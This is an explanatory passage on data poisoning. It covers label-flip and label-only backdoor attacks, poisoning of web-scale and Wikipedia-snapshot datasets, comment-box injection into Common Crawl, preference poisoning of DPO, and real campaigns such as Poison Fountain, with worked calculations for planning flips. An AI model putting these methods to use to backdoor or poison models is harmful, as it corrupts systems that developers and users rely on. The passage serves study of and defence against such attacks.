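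Khaddaj and colleagues find such assumptions in the existing defences. Some assume that poisoned examples differ from clean ones in the network's internal representation. Others assume that the trigger is small, or that training on poisoned examples doesn't improve the model's performance on clean ones. An attacker who knows the assumption can design an attack that violates it.

### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

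Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption that is harder to evade. They define a feature as anything that an input either has or lacks, such as a hat. A feature's strength is how much the model's output on inputs with that feature changes when the training set gains one more example with it. One more photograph of a rare dog breed helps a model recognize that breed a great deal, so the breed is a strong feature, whereas one more photograph with sky in it makes little difference.

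Some defenders assume that a backdoor's trigger is the strongest feature among those that occur equally often. A model trained without the poisoned examples rarely gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger, while a model trained on all of them usually does. At some point between the two, each extra poisoned example must have a large effect, so the trigger is a strong feature. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one.

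To measure how strong a feature is, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 models on random halves of a poisoned CIFAR-10 and estimated how much each training image affects the output on every other image. Images that share a strong feature should raise one another's outputs. If the attacker's trigger is the strongest feature, as they assumed, and the estimates are accurate enough, the group of images that raise one another's outputs the most is exactly the poisoned images. Searching for this group exactly is too slow, so they used an approximate search to score the images and removed those with the highest scores, usually the top 10%.

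The defence was tested against eight attacks, some with changed labels and some with plausible ones. Before the defence, the models correctly classified 11% to 76% of images containing the trigger. After it, they correctly classified 83–85% in all eight cases, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

The assumption failed at first in one case, where 5% of the images were poisoned. Half the training set already contained enough poisoned images to saturate the model, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. A poisoned image outranked a clean one only 61% of the time, little better than chance. Training on 30% of the images instead of half raised this to 99%. The researchers noticed the problem by comparing the scores with their own list of poisoned images, which a developer facing a real attack would not have. The method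 also picks out a strongest feature when the dataset is clean, in which case it would presumably remove genuine photographs.

### What breaks the tie

A learner can identify false labels only with information that the examples do not contain. In the newsletter example, where 100 labels are "spam" and 100 are "wanted", several kinds of outside information could help identify the false ones.

One is a noise model, an assumption about how labels go wrong. If the company knows that every label flips independently with the same probability below one half, choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works. That assumption is false when someone is attacking the data, and the method can then choose the attacker's rule with confidence.

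Redundancy means having several separate sources label the same email. If three people label each newsletter independently and the attacker controls one of them, the other two outvote the false label. Repeating a label across many similar emails is no substitute, since the attacker did that with the 100 newsletters. To rely on the vote, the company has to know that most of the sources are honest.

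A trusted sample can be as small as one newsletter with a verified label, which is enough to decide between the two rules. A trusted sample without labels also helps. If it shows that newsletters are 10% of genuine mail, the company can tell that 200 out of 1,100, or 18%, is too many and that someone has probably added some. The company still cannot tell which newsletters were added, and the check would miss an attacker who had only flipped labels. Blanc generalizes this benefit. Against a nasty adversary who corrupts 5% of the examples, the best guaranteed error for a hedging learner is 7.5%, and a large enough trusted sample of unlabelled inputs lowers it to 5%.

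A record of where each label came from may show that one outside account supplied all 100 "wanted" labels. The company can then discount them, as long as the attacker could not alter the record and the company has some reason to trust that account less than the others.

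## Why the attacker needs no access to the model

In the newsletter example, the person who sent in 100 falsely labelled newsletters did not need to read the spam filter's weights, see its code or send it test messages, because the company's own training run used the false labels to set those weights. Most other attacks on machine learning need more access to the model.

### What each attack has to reach

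Evasion means altering an input until a finished model misclassifies it, as when a spammer rewords a message to get it past the filter. Attackers usually find the right alteration by trial and error. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes black-market services that test a malicious file against anti-virus products before the customer uses it. In model extraction, the attacker also probes the model, sending queries to a public interface and training a copy on the answers. To tamper with a model's weights, an attacker needs write access to the file where the developer stores them.

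| Attack | What the attacker must reach | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The finished model's inputs and, usually, its answers to many trial inputs | One input |
| Model extraction | The finished model's answers to many queries | Nothing in the model; the attacker gains a copy |
| Weight tampering | The stored weights | The weights, directly |
| Data attack | Anything that the trainer will later read | The weights, through ordinary training |

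Bursztein advises developers to limit how many inputs a stranger can test and to keep the system's responses uninformative. These measures hamper evasion and extraction but do little against an attack on the training data, which can succeed without any queries.

Researchers who study data attacks often assume the attacker has very little access. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who uses the web as any visitor does and cannot reach the developer's training code, machines, data or weights. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who can change labels and knows which family of models the victim will choose from, but does not know the loss, the training procedure or the weights.

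### A flip adds the same vector at any weights

For the spam filter, the gradient from one email is (p − y)x, where p is the filter's output, y is the label and x is the list of word counts. With the label 1 it is (p − 1)x, and with the label 0 it is px. Subtracting the first from the second gives

px − (p − 1)x = x.

The output p depends on the weights, but it cancels in the difference between the gradients for the two labels. Changing a label from 1 to 0 therefore shifts that email's gradient by x, whatever the weights are, and changing it from 0 to 1 shifts the gradient by −x.

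The same result follows from the loss. The email's loss is −ln p under the label 1 and −ln(1 − p) under the label 0. The second minus the first is ln(p/(1 − p)), which for a logistic regression is the email's total, w·x. Flipping the label from 1 to 0 adds this total to the loss, so training pushes the total down.

For example, a filter might have weights for only two words, "prize" and "claim". One spam message contains "prize" once, so x = (1, 0). Another contains "claim" twice, so x = (0, 2). The correct label for both is 1, but an attacker flips it to 0. The table shows the sum of the two messages' gradients at three settings of the weights.

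| Weights | p for each message | Gradient, correct labels | Gradient, flipped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | (−0.50, −1.00) | (0.50, 1.00) | (1, 2) |
| (2, 1) | 0.88 | (−0.12, −0.24) | (0.88, 1.76) | (1, 2) |
| (−2, −1) | 0.12 | (−0.88, −1.76) | (0.12, 0.24) | (1, 2) |

With a learning rate of 0.5, the flips lower the weight of "prize" by an extra 0.5 and the weight of "claim" by an extra 1 at every update that uses both messages. These extra amounts do not simply add up over training, because as the filter's outputs change, the updates from the other emails counteract them.

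Because each label flip shifts the gradient by a fixed amount, an attacker can plan the flips in advance. Training settles where the gradients add up to zero. To make it settle at chosen weights, the attacker calculates the gradient of the clean data at those weights and looks for flips whose shifts cancel it. Suppose the data consist of 100 copies of one spam message and the attacker wants the filter to give it p = 0.7. At weights that give this probability, the clean gradient is 100 × (0.7 − 1)x, or −30x. Each flip adds x, so the attacker needs 30 flips, as in the earlier calculation. The attacker needs to know the emails and their labels, but not the filter's current weights.

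### The same result for preference labels

A similar result holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), one way of training on preference labels. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a reference model. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies DPO for log-linear policies. A policy assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. In a log-linear policy, each answer has a fixed list of numbers called features, its score is a weighted sum of those features, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score.

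When DPO compares two answers to the same prompt, the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1 cancels. The comparison then depends on the weights only through Δψ, the features of the first answer minus those of the second. In effect, DPO becomes a logistic regression with Δψ as the input. Write o = +1 if the label prefers the first answer and o = −1 if it prefers the second. Yang and colleagues proved that flipping the label changes the gradient by

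oβΔψ

at every setting of the weights, where β is a constant that the developer chooses. If the features are (0.6, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.4), the label prefers the first answer and β is 0.1, the flip adds (0.05, −0.02) throughout training.

They also derived a minimum number of flips. Their features have length at most 1, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If the clean gradient at the attacker's target has length 10 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 50 flips. Fifty may not be enough, because the shifts also have to point in the right directions. For some targets, no set of flips works.

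Large language models are not log-linear. For other policies that DPO can train by gradient, Yang and colleagues state that the shift generally depends on the weights. A yes-or-no classifier shows why. Changing a label from 1 to 0 adds the total to the loss, however the total is computed, so the gradient shifts by the rate at which the total changes with each weight. In logistic regression that rate is x, but in a deep network the layers multiply one another's weights, so the rate for one weight depends on the others.

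The smallest example multiplies one input x by two weights, u and then v, for a total of v × u × x. The total changes at the rate vx as u changes, and ux as v changes. For x = 1, flipping the label shifts the gradient for (u, v) by (2, 1) when u = 1 and v = 2, and by (1, 3) when u = 3 and v = 1. An attacker who does not know the weights cannot add up these shifts in advance. The flip still pushes the total away from the correct answer, because the training algorithm recomputes the shift from the current weights each time it uses the example. If the developer freezes every layer except the last, the features stop changing and the shift is constant again.

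### Who can write to the training data

Paid annotators choose labels but usually don't choose which examples they label. If 20 people split the labelling of the company's emails equally, each controls 5% of the labels. When the company assigns the emails at random, a dishonest annotator is in a fairly weak position, much like the attacker who can change only a random share of labels. An insider with write access to the finished label file is in a much stronger position because they can read the whole set and pick which labels to change.

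Gupta and colleagues argue that labels are easier to tamper with than inputs because errors are common in labels, especially those from external sources. A loan applicant, in their example, might want a model trained on the altered data to approve the loan. They found that changing two labels from 0 to 4 in a set of thousands of handwritten digits could make a linear classifier read a particular 0 as a 4.

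If a company trains its model on user reports, an attacker needs only a user account to influence the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages for SpamBayes, a spam filter, could make it useless.

Web pages are the easiest training data for an attacker to supply. A language model learns by predicting hidden parts of text, so whoever writes a page supplies both the inputs and the answers. For image models, the label is often a caption that a program copied from the picture's web page.

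### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how an attacker could be sure of getting material into such data. Many image datasets are too large, or legally too awkward, to distribute as files, so their maintainers publish a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures later. Some of the domains expire in the meantime, and anyone can buy them. The new owner then decides which picture the next user receives. The caption stays on the list, so replacing the picture can make a correct label false.

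At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of either LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, or COYO-700M by spending $60 a year on domains. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to collect, so it was already vulnerable on the day of its release, when 0.1% of its images were on domains that could be bought for under $1,000 in total.

To see whether people still downloaded these datasets, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads they could have poisoned.

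The researchers tested the effect on their own copy of LAION-400M. They picked images with suitable captions on domains that cost at most $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of those images (0.00025% of the dataset), and trained a model that matches images to text. The model gave the targeted image the researchers' chosen class in 60% of cases. Attempts to make an image filter reject a harmless picture as unsafe succeeded more than 90% of the time.

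Their second attack used Wikipedia, whose volunteers typically remove vandalism within minutes. Developers train on periodic snapshots of the encyclopedia, however, and the snapshot program copies articles in a predictable order. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would copy a given article. An edit made shortly before then may enter the snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer reverts it an hour later. They estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles, although they expected rate limits and bans to lower the real figure. The median across the languages they studied was 8.2%.

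After the researchers warned the maintainers, six datasets were updated with cryptographic hashes of their images. The most popular download tool also gained an option to check these hashes and detect any image that differs from the original. Three datasets released after the paper's first version had no hashes. Two older sets of face photographs already included them, but almost none of the download scripts people used checked them.

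Hash checks also discard images with harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. The rest had changed, for example because a website had resized them. General web crawls have no trusted original to compare against, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

### Comments on other people's pages

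Graf and colleagues studied public comment boxes as a cheaper route into web crawls. They found comment systems on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers train on. When they replaced real comments in the archived copies with their own text, 71.9% of the replacements survived the conversion from web page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters of Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimate that an attacker's comment could reach the training data through 0.13% of pages.

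At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. In a 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of several sizes. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on live websites, and they note that bot protections, which aren't visible in archived pages, could lower the real rate.

They also trained small language models on text that favoured one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words), the largest model preferred the favoured side 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training on ordinary instructions, the figures were 54.0% and 51.3%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

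The 0.1% in this experiment is a share of tokens, while the 0.13% is a share of documents. A comment of about 38 words is a small part of most pages, so comments on 0.13% of pages would supply far less than 0.1% of the tokens. The experiment with 0.001% of tokens may be closer to a real attack. In that experiment, the largest model preferred the favoured side 63.7% of the time before the further training and 53.6% after.

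### Attempts outside the laboratory

Gmail provides the clearest early case. Spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to skew its filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, according to Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse. They marked huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam", hoping that the next version of the filter would learn from these reports. The number of attempts shows that spammers thought the method worth trying, but Bursztein gives no evidence that the filter got worse.

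Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to attack image datasets. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found a single match in one dataset, a speculator's domain that returned advertisements, and none in LAION-400M.

Propaganda has reached the archives. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found that Common Crawl held 37 English-language articles from the pro-Kremlin Pravda network in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. DFRLab could not test whether a model had learned them, because the large open model it used, Llama 3.1 405B, had a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. But when DFRLab gave the model the first sentence of an older article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine,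 the model reproduced the rest almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023.

Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages from a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. The archive captured many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-China network, without their text, because the text loads through JavaScript, which the crawler does not run. Reproducing an article also shows only that a model memorized it, not that the model would repeat its claims when asked an ordinary question.

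The organizers of Poison Fountain, a more open campaign, want companies' web crawlers to collect faulty training data that damages AI models. Futurism reported in January 2026 that the project had launched the week before and that its members were said to work for major US AI companies. Participating website owners forward requests from AI crawlers to a central service, which generates new faulty text or code each time.

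*Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the release of Poison Fountain to December 2025 and examines whether its output could get into training data. Of 322 samples checked by hand, 68% contained a defect such as broken logic or an invented fact. Even so, 93.6% of the code passed a public reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Less of the text passed, between 0.1% and 50.8% depending on the filter. The filters check whether code and text have the right form, and Poison Fountain's output mostly does.

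Common Crawl stored only 14 Poison Fountain documents in its six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, all from the developer's own feed. A single crawl covers about 2 billion pages. Companies' private crawlers may have collected more, but the companies do not publish what they store. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the output, so they could not show that it affects one.

Some widely reported successes probably involve no training at all. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who invented a hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website and found leading chatbots repeating it less than 24 hours later. Developers do not normally train a model on a new page and release it within a day, so the chatbots presumably found the page through live search. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), coordinated groups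 once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. An operator can fix a false search result by blocking the site, but that does not remove false text that has entered a model's weights. DFRLab regards a full retraining as the only remedy for that.

### What the attacker still needs

An attacker who has no access to the model still needs a way to change its training data. If a hospital trains only on its own radiologists' labels and three people can edit the file, an outsider has to break into the system or win over one of the three. Data attacks are easy when a developer trains on public comments or user reports, because strangers can add to the training data simply by submitting them.

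A precise attack also requires knowledge of the training data. An attacker using Yang and colleagues' method to choose which labels to flip needs the preference dataset and the features of every answer in it. With a deep network, the attacker would usually have to train a stand-in model on similar data and hope that the results carry over. Graf and colleagues point out that developers who publish their data and filters make precise attacks easier, because an attacker can test a planted text against the same filters beforehand. Poison Fountain's operators don't need this knowledge, but they have little control over which mistakes a model would learn.

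A backdoor has no effect until someone gives the model an input containing the trigger. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, contrast backdoors with targeted attacks, which aim at one specific input and leave it unchanged when the model is in use. A spammer can put the trigger phrase in the footer of every message. Someone who has planted a backdoor in a hospital's image classifier still has to get the trigger pattern into a patient's scan. Training text that favours one car maker over another needs no trigger, because ordinary customers will ask the model to compare the two.

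An attacker who cannot query the finished model cannot directly tell whether the attack worked. A spammer can check whether messages reach their own account, and anyone can question a public chatbot. But an attacker targeting a bank's internal fraud model may see only whether a transaction goes through, and cannot tell from an approval whether the false labels caused it.

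## Why a few chosen label changes do more than many random ones

Suppose a training set has ten examples at positions 1 to 10 on a line. Examples 1 to 5 have the label negative, and examples 6 to 10 have the label positive. The learner considers every possible cut, calls whatever lies above it positive and whatever lies below it negative, and picks the cut that disagrees with the fewest labels. With correct labels it picks 5.5, which disagrees with none. An attacker with a budget of two flips can get very different results:

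| Flipped labels | Learner's cut | Training errors | Examples actually misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 9 | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 and 7 | 7.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 7 and 8 | 8.5 | 1 | 3 |

Flipping 2 and 9 doesn't move the cut, because each false label sits among correct ones and moving the cut to fit it would mismatch more labels than it fixed. Both flips therefore show up as training errors. Flipping 6 and 7 moves the cut to 7.5 and leaves no training errors, so the harmful dataset looks cleaner than the harmless one.

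Flipping the labels of examples 7 and 8 does even more damage. The old cut now conflicts with two labels, while a cut at 8.5 conflicts with only one, the correct label of example 6. The learner therefore chooses 8.5 and also gets example 6 wrong, even though the attacker didn't change its label. As with the newsletters, an attacker needs to flip only a little over half of the labels in a region to change the learner's predictions for all of it.

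There are 45 ways to choose two labels out of ten. If the learner breaks ties in favour of the cut nearest to 5.5, changing 26 of these pairs has no effect. Changing a pair causes 0.56 misclassified examples on average, compared with three for the most damaging pair.

Chang, Dobbie and Wicker (2023) warn in *Fast Adversarial Label-Flipping Attack on Tabular Data* that chosen label flips can make a damaged dataset look like an easy classification problem. Their attack looks for labels that a model trained on the clean data fits badly but a model retrained on the altered data will fit closely. The close fit keeps the training loss low, which a developer may take as a good sign. They are most worried about tabular data, because it takes expertise to judge whether a label in a table is correct.

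### One optimisation inside another

An attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible has to solve an optimisation problem that contains the learner's own. Write y′ for the altered labels and B for the budget. The attacker chooses y′ to

maximise the sum of ℓ(y, f′(x)) over the test examples, with at most B labels changed,

where f′ is the model that training produces from the altered data, which means that f′ has to

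minimise the sum of ℓ(y′, f(x)) over the training examples, plus the penalty on complicated models.

The inner problem is ordinary training. The outer goal depends on the attack and may concern the total loss, as here, or the model's answer on one chosen input. For a backdoor, the goal is both a high attack success rate and high clean accuracy.

With ten examples, anyone can check all 45 pairs against all 11 cuts by hand. Larger problems are hard because the effect of one flip depends on the others. Flipping 7 or 8 alone leaves the cut at 5.5, but flipping both causes three misclassified examples, the most of any pair. An attacker who starts with the best single flip might choose 6 and then add 7, which causes only two.

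Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, tried to find the best 20 labels to flip among 300 examples by checking all of the more than 7 × 10³⁰ combinations. The researchers stopped the program after a month. Even the simplest two-level problems, in which every formula is linear, are NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly.

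They therefore solved an easier problem. They looked for labels that the clean classifier would fit badly but a retrained one could fit well, as Chang and colleagues later did. Their method gives each example both labels, in shares that add up to 1. It alternates between training the classifier with the shares fixed and adjusting the shares with the classifier fixed, then flips the labels whose false versions have the largest shares. This took about three seconds for 300 examples. The method does not guarantee the best set of flips, and the month-long search never produced an answer to compare its result with.

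### Flips near the boundary and far from it

The early experiments used support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with the widest possible gap. The usual "soft-margin" version allows some examples on the wrong side but penalises each one. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert such a classifier. They also proposed a defence that corrects the kernel matrix, the table of similarities between examples that the classifier learns from.

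Xiao and colleagues then compared ways of choosing which labels to flip. They used artificial data with 100 training examples and flipped 20 labels with each strategy. The table shows the error rate on 800 test examples, where guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| Data and classifier | No flips | Random | Nearest to boundary | Furthest from boundary | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, straight boundary | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
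| Straight pattern, curved boundary | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Curved pattern, straight boundary | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Curved pattern, curved boundary | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Flipping the labels nearest to the boundary was the weakest of the three deliberate strategies, and in one row it did less harm than random flips. Xiao and colleagues compare it to a thoughtless labeller who gets the difficult cases wrong. The strategy's weak result seems to contradict the ten-point example, where flips near the boundary did all the damage.

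The difference comes from the loss. The learner with ten points counts errors, so each false label adds 1 to the loss wherever it lies. A support vector machine gives each input a score s, and with labels of +1 and −1 its loss is 1 − y·s, or zero if that is negative. Flipping the label of a positive example with a score of 0.1 raises its loss from 0.9 to 1.1, while flipping one with a score of 3 raises it from 0 to 4. Training can leave the first false label wrong with little added loss, but the large loss from the second pushes training to move the boundary.

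On ten real datasets with 200 training examples each, Xiao and colleagues measured how many labels they had to flip to make the classifier as bad as guessing. With curved boundaries, the optimised attack needed to flip between 2.2% and 22.3% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and random flipping needed roughly two to three and a half times as many. Straight boundaries were harder to attack, and the optimised attack needed 17.3% to 44.2%. On several datasets, flipping the furthest labels worked slightly better than the optimised attack, which can happen because the optimised attack is an approximation.

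A curved boundary can bend around individual examples, so each label has more effect, especially in a small training set. On one dataset, the optimised attack needed to flip 1.4% of the labels when there were 100 training examples and 3.9% when there were 300. For straight boundaries, the percentage stayed roughly constant as the training set grew.

The attack also did serious damage to a classifier that used the correction from Biggio and colleagues, although the same classifier withstood random flips.

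### Making a model useless through its labels

An attacker who can act during training has an easier problem. In a logistic regression, as shown earlier, a flip shifts the gradient by x or −x whatever the weights are, and the shifts from several flips add up within a single update. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses this to replace the nested problem with a series of sorting problems. Before each pass through the data, the attacker computes the gradient of the clean data and scores each label by how far flipping it would turn the total gradient away from the clean one. The attacker then flips labels in order of score.

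In one set of experiments, several users supplied the training data, and one of them was malicious. The attacker controlled less than 25% of the examples and flipped only some of their labels, but this was enough to keep the classifier's accuracy near random guessing.

For a given number of flips, attackers did more damage when they had more labels to choose from. For example, an attacker who can flip 5% of all the labels would do more damage by choosing them from a quarter of the data than by flipping every label in 5% of it.

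El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi describe this as the first evidence that label flips alone can make a model unusable, but Xiao and colleagues had already raised the error of small support vector machines to 50% with flips chosen before training. The attacker in the 2025 experiments sees all the model's weights and chooses new flips in every training pass, which is far more access than a spammer or a paid annotator has. The results therefore don't show how much damage the same share of flipped labels would do if the attacker had to submit them once, before training.

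The method is also greedy. It picks the flips that do the most harm in one pass, which may not be the ones that do the most harm over the whole of training. When the attacker can change only a limited number of labels, the method may not choose the best flips for a single pass either, because the published rule can pick examples that already have the label it would give them.

### How many flips change one answer

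A loan applicant who wants one approval only needs to change the bank model's decision on that application. Gupta and colleagues, who found that two label flips could get a handwritten 0 classified as a 4, looked for the smallest number of flips that would let some linear classifier fit all the altered labels and also give the attacker's answer on one target input. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, meaning that no fast method is known, and computed upper and lower bounds on the number instead.

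For the upper bound, they added copies of the target with the attacker's label until the copies outnumbered the training examples. They then trained a classifier on everything and counted the original examples it misclassified. Flipping the labels of those examples would produce a dataset that this classifier fits perfectly. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from about 1% of the training labels for handwritten digits to about 31% for loan records.

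The lower bound comes from splitting the training set into small parts, solving each part exactly and adding up the results. Most of the average lower bounds were close to zero, so the true number of flips could be much smaller than the upper bound.

The upper bound counts every training example that the classifier gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without an attack. This inflates the figure for data that no straight boundary separates well, which may be why the loan records look so robust.

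A low bound can also make an attack look easier than it is, because it shows only that a suitable classifier exists, and training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues retrained on the altered labels, the model gave the attacker's answer for the target 99% of the time on one version of a set of film-review sentences, but only 17% of the time on the digits, which had the lowest upper bound. On census records, adding random flips beyond the bound sharply lowered the model's accuracy without making the attacker's answer more likely.

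### A backdoor made only of label flips

Most backdoor attacks, like *BadNets*, put the trigger on some of the training images. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor without putting the trigger in the training data. Their attack, FLIP, changes only the labels. They had in mind a developer who trusts the source of the images but pays anonymous workers to label them.

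Solving the nested problem directly would mean tracing the effect of each label through the entire training run. FLIP instead imitates a model that already has the backdoor, in three stages:

1. The attacker privately trains models on an ordinary backdoored dataset, in which trucks with the trigger carry the label "deer", and records how the weights change.
2. The attacker looks for labels on the clean images that would change the weights in nearly the same way. At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as partly truck and partly deer.
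3. The attacker flips the labels whose mixtures favour a wrong class most strongly, up to the budget.

The backdoored models stay on the attacker's computer. The developer receives only clean images, some with false labels, but training on them changes the weights in much the same way as training on truck images containing the trigger would.

Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, with three triggers: a faint wave pattern over the whole image, a small black-and-white patch in each corner, and a change to three pixels. The success rates below are for truck images with the trigger added.

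| Labels flipped | Clean accuracy (wave) | Success, wave | Success, corner patches | Success, three pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 150 | 92.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 92.1% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 91.7% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 90.7% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 89.9% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave trigger, false labels on 3% of the images gave the attacker near-total control over how the model labeled trucks carrying the trigger, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 percentage points. The three-pixel trigger never worked well.

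Jha and colleagues compared FLIP with relabelling random trucks as deer, and with relabelling the images that most resembled the trigger. Both alternatives needed about ten times as many flips as FLIP, and those flips quickly lowered clean accuracy. Choosing images by their resemblance to the trigger worked hardly better than choosing at random, so a person would not pick out the useful images by eye.

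An attacker can use FLIP without knowing the developer's exact model. Labels designed for one network had a 98% success rate on a larger network of the same family. In a much harder test, the developer trained only the last layer of a large pretrained model of a different type, and 1,500 flips still had a 40% success rate. Success depended more on how many of the training images the attacker knew. It also varied with the task, levelling off at about 57% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

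Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the attack to test ways of auditing labels against it. Using the truck labels that Jha and colleagues had released, they retrained the network three times with the wave trigger and got an average success rate of 99.7%, with a clean accuracy of 89.5%. They also ran the full attack on three other pairs of classes. The success rates were 99.4% for getting cars classified as trucks, 94.7% for dogs as cats and 94.4% for cats as dogs. Part of the 94.7% is ordinary confusion, since a model trained on correct labels already classified 6.1% of the dog images with the trigger as cats.

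For the corner patches, they got 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. However, they trained only one model and put a patch in only one corner, whereas the original trigger had a patch in each of the four corners. The lower figure therefore isn't a failed replication of the original attack, though it may mean that the backdoor depends on the exact trigger.

Dey and Islam also found that, of the 1,500 false labels in the truck attack, 1,297 were on truck images and 1,209 were "deer". FLIP isn't restricted to those two classes, and a few hundred of the most useful flips fell outside them.

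### Which labels are cheapest to attack

For one kind of network, an attacker can find the best flips exactly. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) studies extremely wide neural networks, which behave like support vector machines with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. If the penalty on complicated models is strong enough, training gives every example the same weight whatever its label, so the attacker doesn't have to retrain the model to test each set of flips. To classify an input, the model adds up its similarity to every positive example and subtracts its similarity to every negative one. The sign of the total determines the predicted class.

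Suppose four training emails labelled spam contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to the total for a new message, and one email labelled wanted contributes −4. The total is 6, so the model calls the message spam. Flipping the label of the first email turns its 5 into −5, which brings the total to −4 and changes the answer. Flipping the labels of both emails that contribute 1 lowers the total only to 2, so the answer stays the same. With two classes, the best attack on a prediction is to flip the labels with the largest contributions first until the sign changes.

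Developers can use the same arithmetic to guarantee that some predictions will withstand label changes. On CIFAR-10, Mohgaonkar and colleagues proved that some predictions stay correct whichever 1,000 labels an attacker flips. An earlier exact method could handle only a few hundred training examples. The guarantee is compatible with FLIP's 99.4% success at the same budget because it covers unaltered images and is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

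The sum also shows why inputs near the boundary are easy targets. If the new message's total were 1 instead of 6, flipping either of the weakest spam labels would change the answer. The distance that matters here is the target's, and the best labels to flip may belong to training examples far from the boundary, as Xiao and colleagues found.

Rare classes are easier to attack because they have fewer correct labels to outweigh the false ones. With 100 newsletters among 1,000 emails, an attacker had to flip 50 labels to create a tie, but with ten newsletters, five flips would be enough. In *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), where trucks made up about 3% of the vehicle recordings, flipping 48 labels, or 0.5% of the training set, caused a classifier to misclassify 95.7% of trucks as cars.

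## Attacks that leave every label correct

Suppose the spam filter gives "prize" and "claim" a weight of 1.1 each, so a message with only these two words has a spam probability of 0.9. As shown earlier, one false label on this message lowers both weights by 0.45. An attacker can do something similar with true labels by sending two emails that the staff want, "prize ceremony" and "claim expenses". If "ceremony" and "expenses" each have a weight of −0.7, the filter gives both emails a spam probability of about 0.6. Their correct label is 0, so each has a residual of +0.6, and an update with a learning rate of 0.5 lowers the weights of "prize" and "claim" by 0.3 each. The spam probability of the original two-word message then falls from 0.9 to 0.83.

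The gradient is (p − y)x, so it depends on the input x as well as the label y. Ordinary training treats the whole pair as a typical example of its class, but checking the label leaves the input unchecked.

### What the attacker changes

The table sorts attacks on training data by what the attacker changes.

| What changes | Example | What a human checker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | A truck labelled "deer", as in the label-only backdoors described earlier | An ordinary picture with a wrong label |
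| Input only | A slightly altered dog labelled "dog" | A correct label and perhaps some faint noise |
| Input and label | A stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit" | An odd mark and a wrong label |
| Set of examples | Extra genuine pictures of a chosen kind, or missing ones | Nothing wrong with any single picture |

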